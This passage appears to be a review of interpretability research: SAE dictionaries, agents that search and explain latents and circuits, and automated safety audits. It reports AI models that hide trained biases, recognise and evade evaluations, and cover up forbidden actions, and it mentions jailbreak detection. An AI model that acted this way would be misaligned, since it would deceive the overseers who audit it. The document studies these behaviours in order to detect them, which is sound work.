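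Kim and colleagues asked three experts to judge latents with a system that shows the passages, labels from three different models, and the scores. Each expert judged some latents by hand, and a classifier extended the judgements to all 16,384. In each expert's results, between 43% and 46% of the latents were noise, meaning that their passages had no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough because the classifier was unreliable on individual latents. For 233 hand-judged latents, Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set prepared by one co-author and Claude Opus 4.8. A rule that used only scores, with the system's default cut-offs, accepted 58% of the noisy latents as well explained. A stricter cut-off would accept fewer noisy latents but reject more good ones.

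If the experts are right, most failures come from the dictionary, and better labels would not fix them. But a latent that looks like noise may still have a function that people don't recognise, such as the counter in Smith's argument. *Interpreto* (2025), a paper on a software library for explaining language models, notes that a concept may be uninterpretable because the model, the set of concepts or the interpretation is bad, and that researchers lack ways to tell which.

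### Controls and other graders

Shortcuts are the easiest of these problems to fix. Chen proposes to treat a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats every rule that ignores the label, and no longer does so when given a shuffled label, one from another latent. On passages cut at random points, predictions by Jev, a commercial model, had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when it used the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. So language models can use labels to predict activity, and researchers can measure how much of a score comes from the label.

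This control does not test the choice of unit. A label for "blue square" would easily outscore a shuffled label about plural nouns, whether or not the network has a unit for blue squares. For classifiers, Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline that reveals only the hidden class names, to show how much of a score can come from knowing those names.

Using a grader from another model family removes quirks that belong to one model, such as a preference for its own wording, but it may not remove much more. Paulo and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar distributions of detection and fuzzing scores to the same labels. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, simulators from three families agreed on about 85% of their predictions. Some of this agreement occurs because the simulators are right, but changing the grader would not remove errors that all the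 families share.

People are a more independent check if they form an opinion before they see the models' answers. One of Kim and colleagues' experts read the models' shared descriptions before the passages and later had to reverse three judgements as a result. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem.

A latent's interpretability can also be tested without labels. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses an *intruder test*, in which a judge sees four passages that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. On 56 latents from dictionaries for a small language model, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84.

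This removes the explainer, so a poor label can no longer hide a clear pattern. The result still depends on the judge. Apart from one small model, the language models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another and at 0.77 to 0.84 with people's. The higher agreement among models may reflect shared habits, but the human scores were also noisier, because people saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent and the models saw 100. The test also measures whether people or language models can recognise a pattern, not whether the network uses it, so the "blue square" latent would score very well and a counter that the network does use might fail.

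Output-based descriptions come closer to testing use. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B write words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the input. Its detection score was only 0.6. They proposed *intervention scoring*, which compares text that the model writes with and without an intervention on the latent:

score = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

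Here p is the probability that the scorer gives the label after reading the text. A strong enough intervention can force almost any output, so the test compares only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test than latents with high scores. Many latents that look meaningless from their inputs therefore have recognisable effects on the output.

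*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that combining descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs gave the best results on tests of both. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that writes both kinds of description and revises them after further tests. On 100 latents, its output descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method. Better output descriptions should correct labels like the seven in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample that missed an effect on the next word. But, as in the colour example, a predictable effect does not show that the network uses the latent as a unit.

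Comparing latents with their neighbours can expose some bad units. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, in which a scorer uses one latent's label to tell passages that activate only that latent from passages that activate only a similar one. A label such as "plural nouns" would score about 0.5 if it fitted both latents equally well. McCann has not yet tried this on automated labels, and estimates that it would take about 32 times as many scorer calls as detection. The method could flag latents that divide one concept arbitrarily, because no simple label would separate them. It would not flag latents for "blue square" and "blue circle", which have accurate labels and a sensible boundary between them.

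## Published feature libraries and the agents that search them

Researchers who study dictionary latents often download a dictionary that someone else trained. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, the website that stores latents and their labels, also lets visitors use the latents to steer models. SAEBench is a set of standard tests for comparing dictionaries. The software library circuit-tracer builds attribution graphs from transcoders that are already trained.

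These resources make latents much easier to study than most alternatives. Anyone who uses a published dictionary doesn't have to train one, and often doesn't have to label it either. A researcher who suspects that a network's real units are curves or pieces of the weights usually has to write the training code, run it and interpret the results before testing that idea. Researchers therefore have an incentive to use the library, and so does a research agent with a fixed budget.

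Teams that use the same dictionary also share its errors, so even if ten teams find the same latent in one Gemma Scope dictionary, they have not confirmed that the latent is a good unit.

Public resources also help critics. Chanin and colleagues used Google DeepMind's dictionaries to study absorption, and Chen found the fuzzing shortcut in tests stored on Neuronpedia. SAEBench includes a measure of absorption, so designers can see a fault that reconstruction scores miss. But its tests mainly compare dictionaries with each other and give little indication of whether a method without latents would explain the model better.

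### A benchmark for searching a dictionary

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents search these libraries. It gave ten agents 20 concepts, including Portuguese text, cats, tax filing and clinical symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT.

The agent writes short probe texts, such as a sentence in Portuguese and its Spanish translation, and sends up to 64 at a time to a search tool. The tool returns either the most active latents or the activity of candidate latents that the agent names. The agent can repeat this any number of times before submitting one latent. It has no access to the internet, the texts used for scoring, or the *expert reference*, a latent that people chose for the same concept with the help of Neuronpedia.

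The *rank* score measures how prominent the submitted latent is. For each text that expresses the concept, the evaluator orders the whole dictionary by activity. If r is the submitted latent's average position and r_ref is the reference's, then

rank = 100 × 2r_ref / (r + r_ref)

A latent as prominent as the reference scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

The *selectivity* score measures how well the latent separates texts that express the concept from controls, such as an English passage about the Portuguese language. If A is the probability that a random text with the concept activates the latent more than a random control does, with ties counting as half, then

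selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2A − 1)

The Portuguese task has eight Portuguese texts and twelve controls, which make 96 pairs. The latent that Claude Opus 4.8 submitted ordered the equivalent of 92 pairs correctly, so A is 0.958 and the score is 91.7.

For the *steering* score, the evaluator steers the model with the latent while it answers ordinary requests. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the answers express the concept. T is the average rating with the latent, T_base is the rating without steering, and T_random is the rating with a random direction of the same length:

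steering = 100 × max(0, (T − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

The overall score is the average of the three. The table gives results for five of the ten agents, averaged over three runs.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
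| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents come close to the reference on selectivity but not on steering. Grok 4.6 had the best steering score, and its latents raised the rating on GPT-4o's scale by about 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 for the reference latents. The top two overall scores are too close to rank, since Kimi K3's varied by about two points between runs.

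Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are weak at finding latents with strong causal effects. The setup probably explains some of the gap. The search tool they describe measures activity and rank but not steering effects, so the agents had to choose steering directions without testing them. Some of the references came from Neuronpedia's steering presets, which people had already picked for their effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a latent's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. Activity on probe texts does not directly measure those connections.

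### How agents misread their measurements

Some failures occurred even though the agent had the relevant information. In the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Portuguese sentence about going to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English. One latent was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The agent submitted that latent anyway, and steering with it produced no Portuguese.

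GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake with clinical symptoms. Its latent had an activity of 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, which suggests that the latent responds to the format of medical records. GLM-5.2 had written this history as a control text, but dismissed the result as negligible in its report. When the evaluator steered the model with this latent, the model responded to a request to introduce itself with a rambling patient history.

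Agents can also read such controls correctly. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a latent for cats and found one with an activity of 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", at 24.54. It concluded that the latent detects the letters "cat", rejected it and found the reference latent.

Running more experiments did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 texts per task on average and tested 20 candidates, while Claude Opus 5 wrote 78 texts and tested 80 candidates. Kimi K3 wrote 39 texts, tested 32 candidates and had the highest overall score.

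Another agent could catch these mistakes by rereading the numbers, and such mistakes will probably become rarer as models improve. Overall scores on the benchmark have a rank correlation of 0.80 with a general index of model ability. But an agent that reads every measurement correctly can still choose only from the latents in the dictionary.

### Latents as the answer key

That choice matters a great deal in the Portuguese task. Kimi K3 found the reference latent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each submitted a different one. All three submissions made the model answer in Portuguese.

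| Latent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, also chosen by Kimi K3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 64.2 |
| Chosen by Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 68.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's latent separates the texts as well as the reference does and steers slightly better. It scores worse on rank because its average position is about 49 times as far down the list. If the reference usually ranked second, a latent ranked 99th would get this score but still be in the top 0.1% of the dictionary.

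The best latent therefore depends on how the three scores are weighted. The dictionary may have arbitrarily divided one property of the network among several latents, or the network may represent several things correlated with Portuguese. The scores can't distinguish these cases, so a high score is not evidence that the network uses the chosen latent as a unit.

An agent can beat the reference, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on steering, but only with an answer from the same dictionary. An agent with Portuguese and English texts could steer without a dictionary, by subtracting the average activations on one set from those on the other and using the difference. The task doesn't accept such an answer, so it can't show whether the dictionary helped.

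The scores also apply only to submitted latents, so an agent that correctly concludes that no latent fits the concept earns nothing, while one that submits its best guess may earn something. Tan and colleagues chose concepts for which people had found a good latent, as the reference's selectivity of 98.9 confirms, so we can't tell from the results what agents do when a dictionary lacks the concept. If developers trained agents on tasks like these, they would reward them for always submitting a latent.

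One remedy would be to remove the reference and its close substitutes from the search tool in some tasks and give credit to agents that report failure. Tan and colleagues suggest other extensions, including more models, wider dictionaries, several references per concept and searches without a given concept. These would broaden the benchmark, but most would still use the dictionary's units.

### An agent that searches and explains

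Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe InterpAgent, which searches the same kind of dictionary and also writes the labels. If a user asks for latents related to Spanish, for example, the system runs a set of prompts through the model, groups the prompts by the patterns of activity they produce, and uses statistical tests to find latents that are more active on Spanish prompts than on others. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

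Another part tries to improve an ordinary label. For each proposed label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and proposes a revision based on the weakest results. One original label described a latent as expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology, but missed the informal French phrasing that the revised labels identified.

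After up to four revisions, a revised label ranked above the original for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These rates are weaker evidence than they look, because one original label competed with as many as four revisions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The true chance level is probably lower, since revisions of the same label are similar and tend to rank close together. A fairer test would compare the original with a single revision chosen beforehand, on texts the agent had not written.

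InterpAgent can report that no single label explains a latent well. When a label about code and equations and another about medical research scored about equally well for one latent, InterpAgent flagged it as polysemantic and reported the competing labels. This is better than stretching one label to cover everything, but it doesn't lead to a new unit, and a "blue square" latent would not trigger the flag.

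The search method requires only a table of how active each unit is on each prompt, so it can work without a dictionary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied their system to MLP neurons in networks trained to have few non-zero weights. An agent could therefore search one model's latents and neurons in the same way and compare the results.

### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the laboratories that did most to develop the shared tools, have both moved away from trying to decompose networks completely. This suggests that the tools have not locked the whole field into that approach.

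In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of Google DeepMind's team said that progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed them. Dictionaries still left large reconstruction errors, which showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. They also wrote that newer models show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising tests, but most existing methods struggle with large models that reason at length and use tools. Two co-authors, Smith and Chughtai, had both published doubts about dictionary features, but the team did not reject SAEs as useless.

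The post also describes a kind of lock-in that the team had experienced. Its members spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged new designs by how well they balanced reconstruction error against sparsity. Those scores improved, but nobody knew what a lower but nonzero error meant in practice. The team learned more from concrete tasks. It had expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved largely false. SAEs were also poor at making a model forget particular knowledge, though they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises a name.

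Google DeepMind therefore recommends SAEs for open-ended discovery, but advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it. In SAEScientist-Bench, every agent receives the concept in advance, which is the situation where this advice counts against SAEs.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in tests that earlier models had sometimes failed, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers there subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from one contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

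The team's new approach is to pick a safety problem, measure progress on a practical task and try the simplest methods first. This guards against improving a score that has no clear meaning, but it can still favour existing tools, because a rival method that nobody has packaged would rarely be the simplest to try. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that what counts as simple depends on what is available, and says that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders.

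Anthropic announced its own change in interpretability priorities on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

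One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitoring may have to rely more on internal activations. Another reason is the need to investigate real incidents, including those where AI systems attacked real people and computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and why it made the decisions it did.

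These reasons would hold even if every latent matched a real feature, so Anthropic's change is weak evidence that its old units were wrong. DeepMind's change is stronger evidence, because dictionaries underperformed on tasks where the team had predicted success. Both changes show that researchers can leave a dominant research programme without a complete replacement.

Leaving SAEs may be easier for large laboratories, which can build their own tools, than for people and agents that depend on published tools. Tan and colleagues released their benchmark nine months after DeepMind's announcement, but it still uses DeepMind's dictionaries for a model from 2024, and they describe SAEs as a cornerstone of interpretability. Anthropic also continued to work on dictionaries. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced an SAE that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

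The shared resources are becoming more varied, however. Neuronpedia now hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens, an improved J-lens that reads out concepts through a linear map at each layer instead of a dictionary (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues released models that translate activations into ordinary sentences, including trained versions for popular open models (2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). And if networks' own neurons are as understandable as Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, researchers can obtain their units without a trained dictionary. An agent that can download several of these tools can compare them with SAEs without first training an alternative itself.

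## A research agent that re-derives published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* an agent they built to study attention heads and MLP blocks instead of dictionary latents. Every transformer has these parts, so finding them doesn't require training a dictionary. The team gave the agent six circuits already explained in published papers and compared its explanations with the published ones.

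The best known of the six circuits is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and *name mover* heads copy the remaining name to the output. The other five circuits perform the same task in Pythia-160M, choose a war's final year, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour, and keep track of which object is in which box.

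The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, doesn't have to find the circuit. It receives a list of the parts and 20 prompts, and explains each part separately. It has three main tools:

- *Attention patterns* show how much a head draws on each earlier token.
- The *logit lens* converts a part's output directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the later layers.
- *Activation patching* replaces a part's output with its output on another prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.

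### One head through the loop

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the name movers in GPT-2 small. To check that it copies names, Wang and colleagues calculated what it would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The agent started with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In a prompt where Kenneth was giving something, the head put 0.87 of its attention on Ryan, the other person. The logit lens often gave the attended name a probability above 0.9. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head attends to the recipient of a gift, the person who isn't acting, or whichever name comes first in a phrase like "Mary and John". To distinguish them, it wrote prompts with other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"),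 reversed the order of the names, added a third person and ran patching experiments.

The agent concluded that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, but does not do this for companies or celestial bodies. This is close to the published account, but the agent also concluded that the head carries information about position and not about which name is involved, because patching didn't transfer particular names. That fits poorly with its own logit-lens results and with Wang and colleagues' copying test. Patching may have failed to transfer names because it changed only one head and left the other name movers working. Wang and colleagues had also found backup heads that take over when the regular name movers are turned off.

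### Agreement with the experts

Once the agent has explained every part, Claude groups parts that seem to do the same job. GPT-5, used as a judge, then matches each explanation to a published one. Haklay and colleagues describe the results as competitive with the human analyses, although the agent's explanations usually did not match them completely.

A one-shot baseline did about as well. In it, the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and had to produce an explanation without further experiments. Similarly, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent for labelling latents failed to beat a simpler labeller. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability agents also gained little from activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

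The agent's experiments may have been more useful than this comparison suggests, because the judge gives no credit for checking that an explanation holds on new prompts. Some circuits are also easy to match without understanding them. In the war-years circuit, the experts put all eight heads in one group and all four MLP blocks in the other, so sorting the parts by type reproduces their grouping exactly. In the box-tracking circuit, 40 of the 64 heads have the same published label, so giving every head that label would be 62.5% accurate.

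Reviewers can also examine how an agent reached its conclusions. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the reviewing system that Tan described. The system examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people, and reran their code. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. In one, an agent repeating the acronym study had evaluated only some of the examples and reported a correlation of 0.66, while the rerun gave 0.72. The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because one failure was enough for a project to count and many failures were coding errors that the agent later fixed.

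### What the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.1, without tools or web access, to describe the indirect-object circuit. They had used 18 of the circuit's heads, which the experts divide into six groups. Claude listed all 16 heads in five of those groups with the right roles, and made only two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also described parts of the circuit from memory, but less accurately.

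Someone reading the agent's work could easily have missed this. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms. It also made mistakes, even though it could recite the right answers. One clue was that the one-shot system described head 9.9 as a "name mover".

Claude could also make good guesses about circuits it didn't remember. It repeatedly said it did not know the box-tracking circuit, but from one example prompt it worked out an algorithm broadly similar to the published one. Simple tasks like this have few plausible algorithms, so an agent may reproduce a published explanation without learning much from its experiments.

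To find out whether the systems used their experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results for the indirect-object circuit:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell substantially for both systems when α rose above 0.7. If Claude had only looked up each head's number in its memory, the noise would have made no difference. The test therefore rules out pure recitation, but Claude may still have used its memory to choose between explanations that fitted the evidence.

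The steady accuracy at moderate noise is harder to interpret, because the real pattern may still have been visible. Suppose a prompt has 16 tokens, and a head puts 0.85 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.01 on each of the others. Shuffling moves the 0.85 to a random token. With α at 0.6, "Mary" gets

0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.35

and the random token gets 0.51. On one prompt this is misleading. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves around while the right name always gets about 0.35, so an agent that compares ten prompts could still find the pattern.

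### Where the experts' labels fall short

Some of the agent's disagreements with the experts exposed problems in the published explanations. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a *previous-token head*, which copies information from each token to the next. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large public collection, and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

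That is still far above chance in a long text, so the label has some basis. Tigges and colleagues included a head in their analysis of this circuit if it scored above 10% on a test of the proposed role and removing it made the model worse at the task. A head can meet both conditions and do something else on most text, so "previous-token head" may describe its part in this circuit fairly but the head in general poorly.

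A bigger problem with the box-tracking circuit is that many of its 40 "value fetcher" heads may not fit their label. These heads are supposed to find the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested them on 500 prompts and found that only 12 of the 40 attended most to the correct object on more than half of them. For five of the heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object above the correct one on most prompts. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

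The circuits may also leave out important parts. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, but found that GPT-2 small could not do the task without the MLP blocks after the first layer. Variengien, a co-author, later ran a stricter test that preserved only certain paths through the network. The model kept 22% of its preference for the right name on average, though this varied widely between prompts. Variengien still thought the circuit was among the best small sets of paths, but concluded that many other paths matter too. Choosing a better circuit isn't simple either, because *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that the usual faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

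### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to evaluate groups of heads without relying on experts. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They call this *swap-invariance*. One set of a head's weights (QK) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what it writes. The team swaps each set separately and calculates

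distance = ½ (√D_QK + √D_OV)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the swap changes the next-token probabilities. It is 0 if nothing changes.

They then calculate a *silhouette score* for each head:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A score near 1 means that the head fits its group well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for five circuits. (The war-years circuit is missing because all its heads belong to one group.)

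| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The expert groups have higher silhouette scores than random ones in every circuit, so they reflect real similarities between heads, but the highest expert score is only 0.21. The agent's average score lies between the random and expert scores in every circuit. Its best run scores higher than the expert groups in three circuits, though that run was picked from 15. In every circuit except the Pythia one, the agent's groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the experts' groupings.

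Swap-invariance evaluates the groups, not their descriptions, so a wrong description of a well-matched group isn't penalized. It also can't assess a head that is alone in its group, because there is no other head to compare it with. Four of the seven expert groups in the Pythia circuit have only one head, and the doubtful previous-token head is in one of those groups. Two heads with no effect on the task would also seem interchangeable, even if they had nothing else in common.

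The method also assumes that whole heads are the right units. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three unrelated jobs. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, connects the pieces of long words, and helps to measure the width of a line of text. If the test prompts contained only years, a swap would reveal only the first job. Even for years, the head attends strongly only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that Luger and colleagues found by trying one year after another. An agent could easily run such a sweep on every head it studies.

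Luger and colleagues suggest testing directly whether this head is really several units by finding weights for three simpler heads, one for each job, that together reproduce the original's output. They also suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, although they know of no confirmed case in a real language model. Even a single head that performs a role may lose it during training. Tigges and colleagues found that this happened to one name mover in Pythia-160M, while the overall algorithm for the task stayed much the same.

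### Circuits with a known answer

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark whose answers agents can't recite from published work. It contains 84 small transformers with 163 labelled parts. Each transformer imitates a short program, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its designers trained particular heads and MLP blocks to carry out particular steps, so the right explanation is known. Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object task because agents might remember it.

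The agent, HyVE, observes a part of the network, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, making at most three attempts. It then gives each part one of five role tags and a short description, and infers the whole network's task. Two language models grade the descriptions and the inferred task, and the lower grade counts.

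| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The scores for role tags are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common tag for MLP blocks and the most common tag for heads would get 104 of the 163 parts (64%) right. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model scored only 0.59 on them.

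Experiments helped more here than in Haklay and colleagues' study, possibly because these agents couldn't fall back on published explanations. Without the testing stage, the share of correctly identified tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.69 for Gemini and from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude.

Still, an agent can often identify the task without understanding the mechanism. Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the networks. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but it ran a causal experiment in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

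Some experiments also could not have exposed the agent's mistake. In the network that calculates the fraction of "x" tokens, one head averages a signal over all the tokens so far. The agent said the head attends mainly to the "x" tokens and proposed to test this by replacing the head's output with its average value. This would disrupt the answer whether the head attended to all the tokens or mainly to the "x" ones. Checking the head's attention pattern would have shown which was true.

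Khan and colleagues also tested three of the models on a natural circuit with ten parts, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human graders rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. Claude at first thought one head was a main carrier of the third number, but removing it did not reduce accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two other heads. Accuracy fell further than it did with only those two removed. Gemini, which wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the ten parts wrong. It often treated logit-lens signals as evidence of a causal role. Two of the circuit's late heads give such signals, but removing either one leaves Llama's accuracy at 100%.

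Neither study shows whether an agent would notice that it had been given the wrong units. In Khan and colleagues' small networks, the listed parts are correct by design, and in Haklay and colleagues' study, the agent must explain every listed part. A harder benchmark could include networks in which two heads share one step or one head performs two steps, and reward agents for reporting that the listed parts don't match the computation.

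## Automated safety audits that can miss what their vocabulary lacks

Khan and colleagues' agents received a correct list of the parts they had to explain. When a company audits a new model before release, the auditor, often an AI agent, has no such list and must find out whether there is anything to explain at all. Lindsey gives the decline in readable reasoning as a reason to look inside models. That decline is not limited to Claude, as OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

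*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful audit that shows the usual steps. The researchers had trained a Llama model to cast doubt on laws that regulate AI, and not to admit it. A program ran 50 general questions through the model, recorded its activations and listed the most active SAE latents with their labels. The auditing agent saw labels about AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked the model about AI policy and found a bias against regulation specifically when the subject was AI. Other tools give the auditor descriptions of neurons, or sentences that another model writes about the activations.

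The labels told the agent where to look. If none had mentioned regulation, it might have asked about something else and found nothing wrong.

### Four ways to miss a fault

A *false negative* is a clean report on a model that has the fault. An audit's *recall* is the share of faulty models that it catches, so a recall of 90% means that one faulty model in ten gets a clean report. An audit based on labelled units can miss a fault for four reasons:

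- There is no unit for the behaviour, perhaps because the text used to train the dictionary contained few examples of it.
- The dictionary splits the behaviour among several latents, so none stands out, or a more specific latent absorbs part of it and the one the auditor is watching stays off.
- A suitable latent is active but has the wrong label, so a search for "deception" skips it.
- A suitable latent exists, but the signal is too weak to activate it and remains in the dictionary's residual.

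These four cases need different remedies, but the auditor can't easily tell which one to use because it finds no relevant label in any of them.

### What a clean report is worth

Here is a hypothetical case with invented numbers. A company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hidden goal. It runs an audit that never raises a false alarm and has recall r. After a clean report, the probability that the model has the goal is

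0.1 × (1 − r) / (0.1 × (1 − r) + 0.9)

This is 1.1% if the recall is 90%, 5.3% if it is 50%, and 9.1% if it is 10%.

Nobody knows an audit's recall for real hidden goals. If the company considers these three values equally likely, the answer for a single report is again 5.3%, because it depends only on their average, which is 50%.

The uncertainty matters much more when the company repeats the audit. If the recall were known to be 50%, ten independent clean reports would reduce the probability to about 0.01%. If the recall might be 90%, 50% or 10%, but is the same for all ten audits, the chance that they all miss a real hidden goal is

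(0.1¹⁰ + 0.5¹⁰ + 0.9¹⁰) / 3 = 0.117

The probability then falls only to 1.3%, which is more than a hundred times as high. Almost all of that 1.3% comes from the possibility that the recall is 10%. If the ten audits also share a dictionary, so that they all catch the goal or all miss it, the last nine reports add no evidence and the probability stays at 5.3%.

### Harmful requests that latents missed

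A *linear probe* takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector, with weights learned from labelled examples. An SAE-based probe does the same with the activations of the SAE's latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The probes had to detect harmful intent in users' requests, even when a jailbreak (a wording designed to get round a model's refusals) disguised it.

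The team tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It had expected SAE latents to help, because a plain probe might learn accidental patterns in its examples, but the plain probes worked almost perfectly and the SAE-based probes did worse. The team also noted that latents that seem interpretable often fail to activate on text that fits their apparent meaning.

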